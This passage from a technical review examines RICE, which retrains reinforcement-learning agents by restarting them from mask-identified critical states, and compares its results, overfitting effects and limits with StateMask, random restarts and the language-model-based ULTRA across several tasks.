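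The theory also assumes that restart states are sampled from all visited states, weighted by importance, whereas the algorithm restarts only from the most important state of each episode. In the three-decision example, if the mask marks only the third decision as critical, training starts at the first or third decision but never at the second. The optimal policy passes through the second, where $\mu$ is zero, so the first version of the bound is infinite. Restarting from randomly chosen visited states would keep the bound finite.

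An infinite bound gives no theoretical reason to expect training to succeed, though it may still succeed. The bound also doesn't include the novelty bonus. Evidence for restarting from critical states therefore has to come from experiments.

### What the retraining achieved

For RICE, Cheng and colleagues retrained agents in eight applications. The results are below, with standard deviations in brackets, and higher scores are better. "PPO" means continued training from ordinary starts at a lower learning rate. "Critical only" means StateMask's retraining method with RICE's mask. "Random restarts" means the full RICE procedure, including the novelty bonus, except that the restart state is picked at random from the episode.

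| Task | Before | PPO | Critical only | Random restarts | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.44 (19.15) | 3638.75 (16.67) | 3652.06 (8.63) | 3648.98 (39.06) | 3663.91 (20.98) |
| Walker2d | 3768.79 (18.68) | 3965.63 (9.46) | 3966.96 (3.39) | 3969.64 (6.38) | 3982.79 (3.15) |
| Reacher | −5.79 (0.73) | −3.04 (0.04) | −3.45 (0.32) | −3.11 (0.42) | −2.66 (0.03) |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.09 (28.34) | 2133.31 (4.11) | 2085.28 (1.92) | 2132.01 (0.76) | 2138.89 (3.22) |
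| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 (0.24) | 14.93 (0.45) | 14.53 (0.33) | 15.09 (0.28) | 16.56 (0.63) |
| Network defence | −23.64 (0.27) | −23.58 (0.37) | −26.98 (0.84) | −25.94 (2.34) | −20.02 (0.32) |
| Autonomous driving | 10.30 (2.25) | 13.37 (3.10) | 7.62 (1.77) | 11.72 (1.77) | 17.03 (1.65) |
| Malware mutation (% success) | 42.20 (6.86) | 49.33 (8.59) | 50.13 (8.14) | 48.60 (7.60) | 57.53 (8.71) |

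RICE has the best average in every row. The comparison with random restarts is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in how they choose the state to restart from. In Hopper, RICE's 15-point advantage is within the noise. In Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the differences are larger than the spreads but only about 0.3 per cent of the return. The gains are clear in driving (5.3 points) and network defence (5.9 points). In malware mutation, the gain is about one standard deviation.

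Overall, random restarts did no better than continued PPO, and their averages were lower in driving and network defence. The novelty bonus and the mixing alone therefore don't explain RICE's gains there, which supports the view that the mask picked useful states. Masks trained with StateMask's matching objective led to almost the same results as RICE's own, with 16.28 in driving, for example.

Cheng and colleagues also restarted from states chosen by two other explanation methods, AIRS and Integrated Gradients. The results fell between those from random restarts and those from states chosen by the mask. But they ran this comparison only on the four robot tasks, where even random restarts came close to RICE in all but Reacher. Driving or network defence would have been a more informative test.

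Another baseline, *Jump-start reinforcement learning*, uses the old policy to bring the new one to its starting points. It scored 11.26 in driving and −22.97 in network defence, lower than RICE in both. In versions of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d that give a reward only once the robot has moved far enough, the training curves show RICE improving faster than all the other methods.

The training algorithm can also matter. One Hopper agent trained with soft actor-critic had stopped improving, and more training with the same algorithm didn't help. Cheng and colleagues then trained a copy to imitate the agent and continued training the copy with PPO. Switching algorithms was enough to give the agent a chance to improve, though RICE improved it most. Someone whose agent is stuck could try another algorithm before training a mask.

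A fair comparison should also count the simulator steps used to train the mask and the extra episode the original agent must run for every critical restart. If continued PPO training were given the same total number of steps, some of the smaller gains might disappear.

### Overfitting to the restart states

In driving, restarting only from critical states lowered the average return from 10.30 to 7.62. Those returns vary widely, but the effect is clearer in network defence, where the average return fell from −23.64 to −26.98. An agent that trains only from the middle of episodes may forget how to play the beginning, or may reach the middle in conditions it never trained on.

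Cheng and colleagues examined this in the malware task by adding the parts of RICE one at a time and running each resulting agent 500 times.

| Training | Start of the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Ordinary | 33.8% |
| Continued PPO | Ordinary | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | Ordinary | 36.2% |
| Mixed starts | Ordinary | 58.4% |
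| Mixed starts and novelty bonus | Ordinary | 68.2% |

The agent retrained from critical states succeeded in half its runs when tested from critical states, but in only 36.2 per cent when tested from ordinary starts. Cheng and colleagues take the difference as evidence of overfitting. Part of the difference may instead arise because a test that begins mid-episode can be easier or harder than a full one. Testing the original agent from the same critical states would have separated the two explanations.

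The actions the agents chose are consistent with the overfitting explanation. The original agent used one action almost exclusively. After retraining from critical states, the agent used a different action almost everywhere, even from ordinary starts. With mixed starts the agent used both actions, and with the novelty bonus it came to prefer a third.

The jump from 36.2 to 58.4 per cent is large, but the further 10 points from the novelty bonus are less certain. With 500 runs each, chance in testing is unlikely to explain those 10 points, but chance in training could, because success rates in this task varied by seven to nine points between repetitions. The complete method averaged 57.5 per cent in the main comparison, compared with 68.2 here. All these agents also trained on the faulty reward that the mask helped to uncover, so the gains might differ under the corrected reward.

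### When restarts have nothing to offer

The method needs an agent that already reaches most of the states an optimal policy would visit, though it may choose the wrong actions there. The Mountain Car agent does not meet this condition. It kept getting stuck, and its episodes contained only states close to the start, so a restart put it roughly where it would have begun anyway. As a result, RICE did about as well as the novelty bonus alone. An agent like this needs to explore more before training the mask is useful.

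A good agent can cause the opposite problem, since it may already take the best action in a critical state. A strong Pong player returns nearly every ball, so the states where the ball approaches are critical, but the agent has little left to learn there. Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering the states in future work, for instance by whether the policy is still changing there or by how badly the value network predicts what happens next. The forced-action test from the previous section would also work for a small number of states. If no alternative action improves the result, there is no reason to restart from that state.

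RICE's own maximising mask can miss the states where the agent makes its worst mistakes. RICE would then never restart from those states, where the agent has most to learn. A matching mask is a safer source of restart states for an agent that makes such mistakes.

### Other ways to use the states in training

As an alternative to restarting, Maliha and Hougen's MAGIC-MASK uses the masked states to steer exploration while the agents train. They report a final reward of 15 in highway driving, against 13 for StateMask, but the comparison is hard to interpret because StateMask does not change how an agent plays.

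In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Yan and Yang (2025) replaced the mask with a language model. Their method, ULTRA, converts recorded episodes into text and uses GPT-4o to pick the critical states. GPT-4o can then suggest better actions for those states or assign extra rewards to the agent's actions there.

They also ran RICE from its released code, which provides a rare outside test. (The table shows average returns, with spreads in brackets. The last column is the version of ULTRA that uses both suggested actions and extra rewards.)

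| Task | PPO | RICE | ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.8 (0.1) |
| Hopper | 3571.68 (85.78) | 3756.24 (69.47) | 3986.52 (71.72) |
| Walker2d | 3639.96 (98.73) | 3721.58 (55.96) | 4206.15 (84.17) |
| Ant | 5865.47 (127.26) | 5932.36 (91.81) | 6249.76 (96.33) |

RICE brought no gain in Pong and a moderate gain in Hopper. Its gains in Walker2d and in Ant, a four-legged robot, were smaller than the spread of the PPO results. The RICE paper also reported modest results on robot tasks. Tan and colleagues did not test driving or network defence, where critical restarts had helped most, so those results still have not been independently checked.

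Two further variants help to separate the effect of which states are chosen from the effect of how training uses them. In Hopper, combining StateMask's critical states with the language model's rewards gave a return of 3801.56, and combining the language model's states with the novelty bonus gave 3788.89. Using both the language model's states and its rewards gave 3890.54. With spreads of about 70, neither change alone clearly improves on RICE's 3756.24, but making both changes does.

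For Pong, Tan and colleagues' prompt explained how the paddle catches the ball and instructed the language model to treat a state as critical if the action there was likely to end the episode early. A mask has to learn this from the reward, so the result doesn't show that language models find critical states better than masks in general. The mask has the advantage when nobody can write such a prompt because nobody yet knows what decides the outcome.
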